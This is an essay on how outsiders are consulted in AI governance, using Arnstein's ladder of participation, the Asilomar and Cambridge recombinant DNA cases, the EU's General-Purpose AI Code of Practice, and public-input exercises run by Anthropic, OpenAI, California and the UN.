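Any rule about powerful AI involves a judgement about how much harm to accept and who should bear the burden of preventing it. Engineers can work out how many honest requests a classifier will block for every attack it stops, but they can't tell from that number alone whether the protection is worth the nuisance. Supporters of broad consultation want people outside the company or agency to have a say in that choice. They disagree about how much say outsiders should have, and they use "consultation" for arrangements that give outsiders very different amounts of power.

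### Five arrangements that people call consultation

In the strict sense, a body consults when it asks outsiders for their views before it decides. Suppose a regulator has to set the cut-off for a classifier that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. It might ask a few security specialists how many attackers would get through at each setting. The regulator picks the specialists, writes the questions and may ignore the answers.

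It could also publish a draft rule and invite comments from anyone before a deadline. American officials call this procedure notice and comment, and Beierle's *Public Participation in Environmental Decisions* (1998) lists it among the traditional methods, along with public hearings and advisory committees. Anyone may respond, but only people who know about the draft and have time to study it will do so. Their comments also come late in the process. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk*, an American study of how agencies assess hazards, criticises officials who ask for comments only after most of the decision-making is done.

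Another option is deliberation by randomly chosen citizens. The organisers draw a sample of the population, often adjusting it to match the country's mix of ages and regions. Participants question specialists who disagree with one another, deliberate among themselves and write recommendations. Fiorino, in *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (1989), reports Harvey Brooks's argument that a small version, the lay jury, is reasonably representative, has members who can reason with experts, and gives lobbyists and the press less chance to sway them. Such a panel normally advises, so this too is consultation unless the authority has promised in advance to adopt its recommendations.

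Multi-stakeholder governance goes further by sharing rule-making among companies, governments, researchers and civil society (charities, unions, campaign groups and other organisations outside government and business). Together they would write the rule on the cut-off, and none of them could change it alone.

Finally, the developers could bargain among themselves and adopt the same cut-off, so that none loses customers by being stricter than the rest. Amodei's proposal that companies in democracies coordinate on the pace of progress has an element of this. Such a deal may make everyone safer, but it is not consultation, because the companies set the terms themselves and need not ask anybody else. Likewise, the White House Accord records what the six companies that signed it would agree to with the government, but not the views of hospitals or patients.

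### How much power each one gives away

Sherry Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked forms of participation by the power that citizens gain. She had advised the US housing department on Model Cities, a federal programme to rebuild poor neighbourhoods, and had seen officials describe almost any meeting as participation. Her ladder has eight rungs:

1. Manipulation: officials put people on powerless committees to win their support.
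2. Therapy: officials treat people's complaints as a fault in the people.
3. Informing: officials tell people what is going to happen.
4. Consultation: officials ask for opinions, through surveys, meetings or hearings.
5. Placation: a few citizens get seats or advise at length, but officials still decide.
6. Partnership: citizens and officials negotiate a share in decisions.
7. Delegated power: citizens hold a majority or a veto over a particular programme.
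8. Citizen control: citizens run the programme.

Arnstein calls the two lowest rungs of her ladder of participation "nonparticipation" and the next three "tokenism". Real power begins with partnership, where the two sides agree on ground rules that neither can then change alone. In Philadelphia, residents threatened to protest against the city's application for Model Cities money and won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee. They also got more than $20,000 a month, which paid for their own organisers and planners, and they could hold up a plan until the city negotiated with them. A group that joins a committee on frontier AI without access to the models or money for staff would have far less influence, even with the same number of seats.

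On this scale, expert advice and comments on a draft count as consultation. A citizens' panel does too, though it would become delegated power if the authority bound itself to follow the panel's recommendations. Multi-stakeholder governance is partnership only if the groups outside government and industry can block a decision. Bargaining among companies falls outside the scale because each company gives up some freedom to its competitors but none to the public. A company that asks thousands of people about a safety policy has not formed a partnership with them if it can later rewrite the policy alone.

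Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder was a simplification. She wrote that citizens and officials are both divided among themselves, and that in real life there might be 150 rungs. Delib's *Arnstein's Ladder of Citizen Participation* adds that a higher rung isn't always better, since people sometimes just need information, and consultation can have legal force. Delib sells consultation software, so it has a reason to defend the middle of the ladder, but one of Arnstein's examples supports its view. Planners in Denver assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed lessons in being better consumers. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to create credit institutions instead of holding the lessons.

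The Denver residents improved the plan without any formal power over it, but they had no assurance that officials would listen the next time. The ladder measures that assurance rather than the quality of the decision.

### The case for including outsiders

In 1990 Daniel Fiorino, a policy adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency, compared five ways for ordinary people to influence decisions about environmental risk: hearings, ballot initiatives, surveys, negotiated rules and citizen review panels. *Why Should the Public Participate in Environmental Decision-Making?* (Kiss, 2014) summarises his three grounds for involving them. The normative ground is that rule by technical experts alone is incompatible with democracy. The substantive ground is that lay people's judgements about risk can be as sound as experts', or sounder, because lay people notice problems and solutions that experts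 miss. The instrumental ground is that participation makes decisions more legitimate and leads to better results.

Someone can accept one of these grounds and reject the others, and each is a reason to include different people. The normative ground is a reason to include those who bear the risk, and the substantive ground is a reason to include those with useful knowledge. On the instrumental ground, the most urgent people to include are those who could obstruct the rule.

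**People who bear a risk should have a say in it**, on the democratic principle that people are entitled to some influence over decisions that seriously affect their lives. A developer that releases a model with strong hacking skills exposes hospital patients to danger, including patients who have never used the model. Those patients have no influence through the market, because they aren't customers who can take their business elsewhere. They should therefore have a say some other way, but it need not be direct under this argument, and an elected representative might be enough.

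However, a frontier model could affect almost everyone, so the principle seems to require consulting the whole world. Kiss describes an especially demanding version from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in which a decision is legitimate only if everyone affected accepts it. No rule on AI could meet that standard. Environmental critics of Habermas add that future generations cannot join the discussion.

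Habermas did not think that real discussions could meet his conditions for a fair one. He meant the conditions as a standard for judging how far each discussion falls short. For practical purposes, *Inclusive Risk Governance* (Renn and Schweizer, 2008) proposes involving those who can contribute the relevant knowledge and values. A consultation can then cover the main positions without hearing everyone who holds them, and people who face a large risk they cannot avoid would have the strongest claim to take part. This makes the principle workable, but somebody still has to decide which positions count, and whoever does so has a good deal of power over the result.

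**Outsiders know things that developers do not.** Good rules depend on facts about how people use a system and whom it harms, and many of those facts can't be found in a laboratory. Hospital staff, for example, know which of their machines run old software and how long they can manage without them. The National Academies describe a similar case at Hanford, a former nuclear weapons site in Washington State. A working group with a wide membership, considering how to clean up the land, asked for different analyses depending on whether people would later farm an area. Scientists could measure the contamination, but they also needed to know how people planned to use the land.

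Margolis (1996) points out in *Dealing with Risk* that risk assessment involves complicated trade-offs, often on matters beyond a lay person's normal experience. This is a serious problem for frontier AI, since few people can check whether a test of a model's hacking skills was sound.

Fiorino (1989) argues in *Technical and Democratic Values in Risk Analysis* that lay judgements of risk are "not inferior, but different". People may worry more about a nearby waste facility than about radon, a natural radioactive gas, in their homes, even though radon is the greater danger. In his view this isn't irrational, because they also care about whether the risk is fairly shared, whether they can control it and whether they trust the institution that imposes it.

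This answer works for deciding which risks people should have to tolerate, but not for estimating how large a risk is. Radon will harm people whether or not they worry about it, and a classifier's error rate doesn't depend on anybody's values. The public therefore has a stronger claim to help decide what a safeguard should protect, and what to give up for that protection, than to judge whether it works. Laird (1993) observes that Americans already take part in decisions on nuclear plant sites and limits for toxic chemicals, and sees no need to exempt highly technical matters from democratic practice.

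Leaving all decisions to experts would not end disputes, because experts disagree. Fiorino recounts Dorothy Nelkin's study of disputes over a nuclear power plant in New York State and a new runway at Boston's airport. Technical advice clarified some choices but also increased the conflict, and people tended to trust whichever experts supported their position.

**Rules made with others are easier to carry out.** The reasoning is that people who have had a fair hearing are more likely to accept a rule, and so less likely to fight or evade it. Fiorino's case for participation, as Kiss reports it, is about legitimacy and results, so the claim about obedience goes a step further. Holmes, in *Translating Goals to Practice*, gives the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which brought opponents into negotiations over new rules partly to avoid lawsuits that could delay them. Most rules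 for frontier AI bind developers, so this argument gives companies a strong claim to be consulted. It gives the public a weaker one, except where the public can obstruct a project, as residents opposing a data centre can.

An organisation that mainly wants acceptance may be tempted to consult people only for show. Arnstein describes a meeting in New Haven where officials, facing about 500 mostly hostile residents, asked for a show of hands on each part of a finished proposal, including a health clinic, which hardly anyone would vote against. The officials could then claim that residents had taken part in the planning, although no resident had helped to write the proposal.

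The New Haven residents saw what was happening and demanded control. Their neighbourhood corporation later won 11 of the 21 seats on the programme's board and most of the planning budget. Manufactured consent can therefore fail even as a way to get a project built. Consent is harder to fake when participants help to set the agenda, choose some of the experts and can publish a dissent, and when the authority has to explain why it rejected their advice. The residents lived close together and could organise, but the users of an AI system are scattered across many countries and may never learn that a company has cited their approval.

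### What each group knows and what it wants

| Group | What it can contribute | Interests it brings |
|---|---|---|
| Technologists, inside and outside companies | How models fail, which safeguards work and what a test can detect | Careers and belief in their own methods; some own shares in a developer |
| Companies, both developers and their business customers | Costs, timetables and records of real use and misuse | Profit; a developer may want rules that rivals can't meet, and a customer may want the developer to carry the liability |
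| Academics | Methods for checking claims; lessons from law, medicine, economics and earlier technologies | Funding and publication; some rely on developers for money or access to models |
| Civil society | Reports of harm from members and clients; practice in challenging officials | The organisation's cause and the wishes of its members and donors |
| The wider public | Which risks and inconveniences people would accept, and in return for what | Safety, work, prices and useful services, with little time to study the rules |

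Having an interest in the outcome is not a reason to exclude a group, because every group has one. A developer with a financial reason to call a safeguard impractical may still be right, and a business customer who uses the safeguard every day can help check the claim.

Organisers often treat civil society and the public as one group. Fiorino found that the public usually took part in national decisions on risk through interest groups or "participation professionals". A campaign group may know and care far more about AI than the average citizen, which makes it a useful critic but a poor guide to what most people want. Random selection can correct for this by bringing in people who would never have joined a campaign or answered a call for comments.

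A long list of participants can also leave out whole groups of people. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) names contributors from more than 40 organisations in China and several other countries. The organisations include Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, MiniMax, and universities in Britain, Germany and Brazil. The list has many technologists, companies and academics, but no trade union or consumer group. The report's proposals are therefore weak evidence of what workers or consumers would accept, though they may still be right.

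### Three test cases

**An AI company polls 1,000 citizens and then decides alone.** Suppose 62% say the company should block more suspicious requests, even at some inconvenience to honest users. If the sample is random, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the company can be fairly confident that most people would give this answer, but they might change it after learning what the inconvenience involved or what else the company could do. Arnstein describes surveys in which poor mothers put small playgrounds at the top of their wishes. Most didn't know what other options they had, and she suspects that free health insurance would have pushed playgrounds down the list.

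The poll is a form of consultation, and it would be more useful if outsiders helped write the questions and the company promised to publish the results. It does little to satisfy the normative ground for consultation, because the public can't remove a chief executive who ignores them the way voters can remove a minister.

When a government consults only developers, an elected body still decides, which partly meets the demand that people have a say. Developers also know the most about what their models can do, and a rule written without them may be unworkable. But they are less likely to know how a blocked request delays repairs at a hospital, and they have no commercial reason to give much attention to problems that fall on other people.

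If officials let the developers draft the rule, they give them enough power for a high rung on Arnstein's ladder. But she designed the ladder for people whom officials had shut out, and a high rung doesn't show that the right people are taking part. A government can widen the range of advice by seeking out those who bear the burdens. It may also have to pay them, since a patients' group cannot send staff to months of technical meetings as easily as a large company can. The National Academies suggest travel money and expert assistance to help such groups take part.

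**A scientific panel sets the acceptable level of risk.** Suppose the panel estimates that a model creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. That averages one death a year, the same as a faulty product that kills one person every year, yet many people would think the possible attack worse. According to Kiss, the risk researcher Ortwin Renn found that people consider a risk's potential for catastrophe, whether they can control it and whether everyone shares it equally, as well as the expected number of deaths. A panel can study these attitudes, but it can't determine by experiment how much weight each one should have.

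Scientists can estimate a risk and leave politicians to decide whether to accept it, but the two tasks are not fully separate in practice. The US National Academy of Sciences drew a distinction of this kind in 1983, and the Environmental Protection Agency adopted it. When data are scarce, though, the scientists' choice between a cautious and an optimistic assumption can determine the answer, so the agency tried to expose those assumptions to public scrutiny. Brooks, the advocate of lay juries, thought it even better to keep experts and generalists in continuous discussion.

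Politicians may give way to lobbyists or think no further than the next election, which is the best argument for letting a panel decide. But a legislature can protect experts from that pressure and still choose the goal itself. In Britain the government sets the inflation target, and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. A law on frontier AI could similarly set the tolerable level of risk and leave a panel to judge whether a given model exceeds it. The Commons committee's plan divides the work in much the same way.

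### Who should have the final say

The best-known model of shared authority comes from the internet. In 2005 the UN's Working Group on Internet Governance (WGIG) defined internet governance as governments, the private sector and civil society, "in their respective roles", developing and applying "shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures, and programmes" that shape how the internet grows and is used. WGIG added that each group's role would vary by issue, so the definition leaves open which group prevails when they disagree.

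In this model, participants don't have to be elected, and the rules depend in large part on their willingness to use them. This suits technical standards, because a network that ignores the common standards cannot exchange data with the others. Frontier AI developers have no such reason to comply, because an AI model still works if its developer skips a safety test, and it may reach the market sooner. Shared rule-making for frontier AI would therefore need someone with the power to enforce the rules, in most cases a government.

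Governments kept the final decision in the internet's case too, at least on broad policy. WGIG wrote the definition of shared governance, but its role was consultative. BTW Media's *Working Group on Internet Governance Forty Members No Global Electorate* explains that it could neither legislate nor bind governments. It met four times in Geneva between November 2004 and June 2005 to prepare for negotiations at a UN summit. An account published by Tudor Rose says that it held open consultations at every meeting and was "not a negotiating group".

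The UN reviewed the results of that summit 20 years later. CircleID's *WSIS+20 A Small Light of Hope in a Darkening Political Landscape* describes six months of stakeholder consultations and negotiations between governments. The General Assembly adopted the final text by consensus on 17 December 2025, according to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*, and made the Internet Governance Forum, where all the groups meet to talk, permanent. An open forum does not by itself give poorer participants equal influence. Global Partners Digital (2025) reports that developing countries complained during the talks that governments and industry in richer countries increasingly shape decisions affecting them.

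In the alternative model, an elected government takes advice from all these groups and then decides. It can compel a developer to comply, and voters know whom to blame. But an election gives people one vote on hundreds of issues and can leave a minority unheard for years. When Daniel Moynihan argued that city councils already represented their communities, Adam Walinsky, whom Arnstein quotes, answered with the example of Bedford-Stuyvesant. This poor district of New York had 450,000 residents, but they needed a lawsuit to get their first member of Congress, in 1968.

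Elected government has the better claim to the final say on binding limits for frontier developers, because it can enforce them and the public can replace officials who use that power badly. Walinsky's example is a reason to supplement elections by consulting people, especially those whom elections serve poorly. Shared rule-making could still work for matters such as a common format for incident reports, where the participants know the details and all benefit from using the same one. The technical agency Amodei wants could set detailed thresholds under the elected model, provided legislators define its aims and can correct it.

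National elections cannot settle who should decide for the rest of the world. An American law on frontier models would affect people in Nigeria and Bangladesh who cannot vote in the United States. The World Internet Conference proposes a global framework centred on the United Nations, which would at least give those countries' governments a say. But some UN members don't hold free elections, so their governments may not represent their people. Consultation across borders could reach some of those people directly, but a foreign government could ignore them without losing votes.

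## Consultations that have been held and what they changed

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join genes from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA, and worried that it might create new diseases. Scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, wrote the first safety rules in 1975. A year later, a board of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, examined the same research and reached its own conclusions.

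### The scientists at Asilomar

Much of the research used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford had planned to insert genes into the bacterium from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, but Berg postponed the experiment after other scientists objected. Nobody knew whether an altered bacterium could spread disease if it escaped, and the experiments that might answer this also looked dangerous.

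*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how the scientists organised themselves. In 1973 researchers at a conference voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazard, and the academy put Berg in charge. In July 1974 a small committee he had picked asked scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment until an international meeting could discuss them. Berg also drew up the final invitation list. About 90 American scientists and 60 from 12 other countries met for three and a half days in February 1975. Sixteen journalists also came, after agreeing to file no stories until the meeting ended.

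Ordinary citizens had no part in it. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter saying that decisions "must not be made without public participation". Participants received copies of the letter but never formally discussed it. A panel of lawyers warned them that the public and the government would insist on having a say.

Three working groups reported on different kinds of experiment. The organisers then stayed up through the last night writing a statement that matched precautions to the estimated danger. The precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened organisms that could not survive outside them. On the final morning Stanley Cohen, one of the inventors of the technique, protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. Only four or five people voted against the statement.

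The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The scientists could move this fast because they had written the rules they would have to follow, and because a laboratory that ignored them risked its funding. The restrictions stayed largely in place until the end of 1978.

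They did not end the dispute. Fredrickson recounts the years of town meetings, draft laws and attempts to stop the research in court that followed. He directed the NIH for most of that period, so he saw the quarrel from the scientists' side. He doesn't claim that inviting the public to Asilomar would have prevented it. But the conference could not represent people who lived near the laboratories, and some of them soon wanted to judge the danger for themselves.

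### The residents of Cambridge

Harvard was preparing a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also in Cambridge, had its own plans. On 23 June 1976, the day the NIH released its full guidelines, residents packed City Hall for a public hearing. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* describes the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, as a longtime enemy of Harvard who warned of a creation that might turn on its creator. At a second meeting, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments requiring P3 or P4 containment, the two highest levels, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*.

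The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. In his letter of 6 August (City of Cambridge, 1976), he explained that he had rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral citizens. He had also rejected a panel of scientists because the disagreement was among scientists, and it would be hard to find any who had not already taken a side.

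Sullivan chose residents "from different walks of life", including a structural engineer, a public health nurse, an infectious disease doctor, a businessman who was a former mayor, and a nun who was secretary of a hospital's board. None of them did research. They could hire scientific consultants with Sullivan's approval, and they could ask the universities for laboratory plans and safety committee reports. He asked them only whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in the city.

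The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25, The Harvard Crimson reports. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The main addition required P3 experiments to use a weakened strain of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside a laboratory. According to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, the board's chairman, Daniel Hayes, said the idea came from a University of Michigan study and would add caution "at not much trouble to the researcher". The Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, thought the rule stricter than necessary. He and George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praised the board's work.

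Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban failed in February, and that he then joined the other eight councillors in adopting the board's recommendations. The new law created a five-member city committee to oversee the experiments. According to a catalogue note on the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant Molecule Technology*, the law also required the universities to include laboratory technicians on their own safety committees and to train workers in safety.

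The board's decision is good evidence that lay people won't simply forbid what they don't understand. Its members had months to study one question, and both sides respected them. The delay disrupted Harvard fairly little, since its new laboratory would not open until May or June anyway, but MIT had P3 laboratories ready and had to wait.

The board also had blind spots. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, complains that the debate at the time was almost all about accidental release and ignored deliberate misuse. Sullivan's narrow question did not encourage the board to look further. The Cambridge council could ban the experiments inside the city limits, an advantage few consultations on AI share, but one councillor noted that scientists could still have moved to the next town.

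### How the EU drafted its Code of Practice

The consultation on the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice involved far more people. The AI Act sets out what developers must do but gives little detail on how, which the Code is meant to supply. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, invited participants in July 2024. Nearly 1,000 people took part in the online opening meeting on 30 September, according to the Commission. They came from AI companies, universities, civil society, groups representing authors and other copyright owners, and national authorities.

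The European Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to chair four working groups. The first dealt with transparency and copyright, and the others with assessing the most serious risks, reducing them by technical means, and managing them inside a company. The chairs wrote the text and participants commented on it. According to the Commission, participants at the November 2024 meetings could speak, question the chairs, and answer the chairs' questions in online polls. Developers also had separate workshops.

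| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | The AI Office calls for participants |
| 30 September 2024 | Opening meeting |
| November 2024 | First draft, after nearly 430 submissions |
| December 2024 | Second draft; comments due by 15 January |
| March 2025 | Third draft; comments due by 30 March |
| 2 May 2025 | Deadline in the AI Act, which the drafters miss |
| 10 July 2025 | Final Code |
| 2 August 2025 | The Act's duties for new general-purpose models begin |
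| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |

In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs acknowledge that they had little time between receiving comments on the first draft and publishing the second, so they concentrated on clarifying and adding detail. By March, in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they were asking for more time to consult.

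Sources give different reasons for the missed deadline. Kroet (2025) reported in February that the chairs wanted more time to incorporate feedback from industry. In a message quoted by Lexis+, the AI Office told participants that it had prioritized longer feedback rounds because all stakeholders had requested them. Newman (2025), in *AI model providers to see EU code of practice in July*, adds that the Commission was aligning the Code with separate guidelines and wanted the support of major AI companies while the US government applied pressure. These explanations can all be true, and they suggest that some of the extra ten weeks went to listening more carefully and some to making the text acceptable to the companies.

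By the end, more than 1,400 stakeholders had taken part in 18 meetings and sent over 1,600 responses across the three drafts. These figures come from the AI Office's closing message to participants, reproduced in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. That averages little more than one response per stakeholder, so many probably did not comment on every draft. Organisations with policy staff could do more; the nonprofit Partnership on AI, for example, says it contributed to all four working groups and commented in writing on several drafts.

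### Discrimination in four versions of the text

The Code lists dangers that every developer of a model with systemic risk must study. The first draft named six: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the automation of AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The second draft covered only illegal discrimination. The third moved discrimination to a list of risks that developers might consider.

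Civil society groups and several members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act objected. They argued that a law meant to protect fundamental rights should not leave the risk of discrimination to the companies' discretion. The compulsory list of risks in the final Code covers weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not on it, but developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

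The critics therefore recovered part of what they had lost between the second and third drafts. A developer that finds a serious risk of discrimination must deal with it, but the Code doesn't require every developer to run the full analysis for discrimination, as it does for cyberattacks. The change came after the protests, so they may have influenced it, though the chairs may have had their own reasons.

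The automation of AI research was also removed from the compulsory list. It attracted less attention at the time than discrimination did, but by 2026 Amodei and others were giving it as one of their main reasons for slowing down. Even in a consultation of 1,400 people, participants can give too little weight to a danger that few of them have encountered yet.

### Complaints and signatures

Copyright owners wanted strict technical limits on training with protected works, while developers wanted more freedom. The final text requires signatories to obey robots.txt and other appropriate machine-readable signals. Robots.txt is a file that lists what automated programs should not collect from a website. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) notes that robots.txt was not designed for this purpose and that the owners thought it gave them too little control. A researcher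 had listed six alternatives, but the owners, whose interests vary, could not agree on a replacement, so the chairs had no single demand from them to adopt.

Some developers and some of their trade associations complained that the final Code went beyond the AI Act, while others in the industry welcomed the changes. Kroet (2025) reported in May that the US Mission to the EU had also criticised the Code. Associations and NGOs denounced an intense lobbying campaign by large technology companies, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’*. Civil society groups acknowledged that the last version was better but were still dissatisfied.

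Complaints from every side don't prove that the chairs found a fair middle, because each side had a reason to ask for more than it expected to get. The sides also had unequal bargaining power. The Code is voluntary, so a developer could threaten not to sign, while a patients' group or a photographers' association could only withdraw from the discussion, which would have mattered much less to the Commission.

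This power had limits, since a developer that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that it complies. Signing also saves a developer some paperwork and uncertainty. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and major Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign.

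The final text, which came out of the largest of these consultations, has 40 measures. On safety, it requires developers to have outside evaluators test a model with systemic risk unless they can show that the model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or cannot find a qualified evaluator. The consultation gave outsiders a say in how companies assess danger, but each developer decides how much risk to other people is acceptable. It must set this limit in advance and in measurable terms, which makes the limit harder to move just before a release. Developers have to publish summaries of their safety reports only in limited circumstances, so the public will often be unable to see where a company has set its limit.

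### The Code since enforcement began

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers and saw the requests at first hand, writes that the AI Office now expects a developer either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters another way. If he is right, the regulator is using a voluntary document as the standard for all developers.

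The AI Office sent one set of requests to developers of some of the most advanced models, covering safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if a company's answers are insufficient. These requests show that the AI Office is using its powers, but only a withheld release or a repaired fault would show that the Code has made a model safer.

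Developers and officials are still working out what parts of the Code mean. In October the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of a single commitment, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It focuses on the measure that requires developers to assign four duties: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It explains that this measure needs clarification most, and gives developers a checklist.

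Signatories discuss how to apply the Code in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office. People outside the companies have less regular ways to take part. They can report suspected violations through a complaints or whistleblower tool, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, and 60 independent experts advise the AI Office on enforcement. Complaints can expose breaches, but they are a poor way to influence how the companies and the regulator agree to interpret the Code.

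### Anthropic and OpenAI ask the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, ran a consultation called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked roughly 1,000 American adults what principles an AI system should follow. They recruited the sample to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region.

Participants used Polis, an online tool where people read short statements and choose to agree, disagree or pass. They could add their own statements but could not reply to one another, which avoids arguments but rules out real deliberation. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

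Polis sorts people into groups that tend to vote alike, and here it found two. The researchers then favoured statements with support in both. In simplified form, the score for a statement is the share of the first group that agrees multiplied by the share of the second:

*score = p₁ × p₂*

A statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other accept scores 0.72. If 95% of one group but only 20% of the other accept it, the score is 0.19, however large the first group is. The method protects a minority from being outvoted, but it also removes the questions that most divide the public, which may be the ones that most need a decision.

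The researchers merged similar statements and rewrote them as principles for training a model. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's list, but the public's list put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. In this kind of training, a model criticises and revises its answers according to the principles, then learns to prefer answers that fit them better.

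The two models did about equally well on language and math tests, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test, with the clearest differences for disability and physical appearance. The models' answers reflected similar political views. This is unusually direct evidence that public input can change a model's behavior, but it comes from one comparison between research models. That comparison also can't separate the effect of what the public wanted from the effect of how the researchers chose and worded the principles.

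The exercise had a smaller effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. Anthropic had not promised to adopt the public's list, and participants had no vote on which parts it kept.

In 2023, OpenAI paid ten outside teams $100,000 each to try out methods of public input. In August 2025 it published the results of its own consultation, which it called collective alignment. More than 1,000 people in several countries read prompts on contested subjects, ranked possible answers and explained their choices. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and found that the two mostly agreed. It turned the disagreements into proposed amendments.

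OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, mostly clarifications, and put off or rejected others. For example, participants were more willing than OpenAI to let a model write political material tailored to a particular audience, but OpenAI declined to allow this because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. It may well have been right, since participants were judging single answers and had little reason to consider the combined effect of millions of them. Still, the case shows that OpenAI had the final say. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing which proposals it turned down and for releasing the data, because outsiders can then question its reasons.

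Both companies asked how a model should talk to its users, so participants could influence, for example, the wording of a principle on fairness. Neither company asked whether to train a more powerful model or when to release it, which are the decisions that the calls for slow rollout are about.

### Expert advice in California and at the United Nations

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. At the same time, he asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to guide a working group on frontier models. They published a draft report in March 2025, took public comments for about three weeks and issued the final report in June.

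The group called for developers to disclose more about their safety practices, outsiders to be able to check companies' claims, the state to collect reports of harmful incidents, and whistleblowers to have legal protection. It neither endorsed nor opposed any particular bill. In July Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, amended SB 53 to add transparency and reporting duties, and said he was drawing on the group's report. Newsom signed SB 53 in September, a year after the veto.

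Few consultations on AI have led so quickly from a recommendation to a binding rule. This was partly because the governor who commissioned the report also had to sign the bill and had already rejected a stricter one. The experts may have given both politicians a compromise they could defend as much as a new idea. The law left out the outside checks, which Newsom's recommendations of November 2026 would add.

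In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to bring in the rest of the world. The panel has 40 experts from all regions, who serve in a personal capacity. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over the objections of the United States. They are to publish a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, without recommending particular policies.

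The Dialogue is a meeting where governments and other groups can discuss that evidence and compare their rules. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Its resolution covers only non-military uses of AI and gives neither body the power to set rules or inspect companies.

This arrangement gives a country with no frontier developer an assessment of the risks that no company wrote and a place to raise its concerns. But the countries where the leading developers operate can ignore both. The panel's reports would matter more if a government with power over those developers used them to set a threshold, as California did with its experts' advice.

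### Power and results compared

The table lists the consultations roughly in order of how much power participants had, from most to least. The California group ranks above the public consultations because its members wrote their own recommendations, though officials could ignore them.

| Case | Power participants had | Change that can be shown |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 1975 | Scientists wrote the rules for their own field; the public had none | The NIH adopted the rules the next day for laboratories it funded |
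| Cambridge board, 1976–77 | Residents questioned both sides and advised a council that could ban the work | The city allowed the research under stricter rules and set up an oversight committee |
| California working group, 2024–25 | Experts advised a governor and legislature | SB 53 gained transparency and reporting duties, but no required audit |
| EU Code of Practice, 2024–25 | Participants commented on drafts by independent chairs; developers could also refuse to sign | The text changed between drafts, and the AI Office now uses the Code in enforcement |
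| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Participants proposed principles and voted on them; Anthropic chose what to use | A research model showed less bias, and Claude gained one principle |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | Participants ranked answers; OpenAI decided on each amendment | OpenAI clarified parts of its Model Spec |
| UN panel and Dialogue, from 2025 | Experts report and governments talk; neither body can bind anyone | New international forums, with no binding rule for developers |

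## Why consultation is hard in practice

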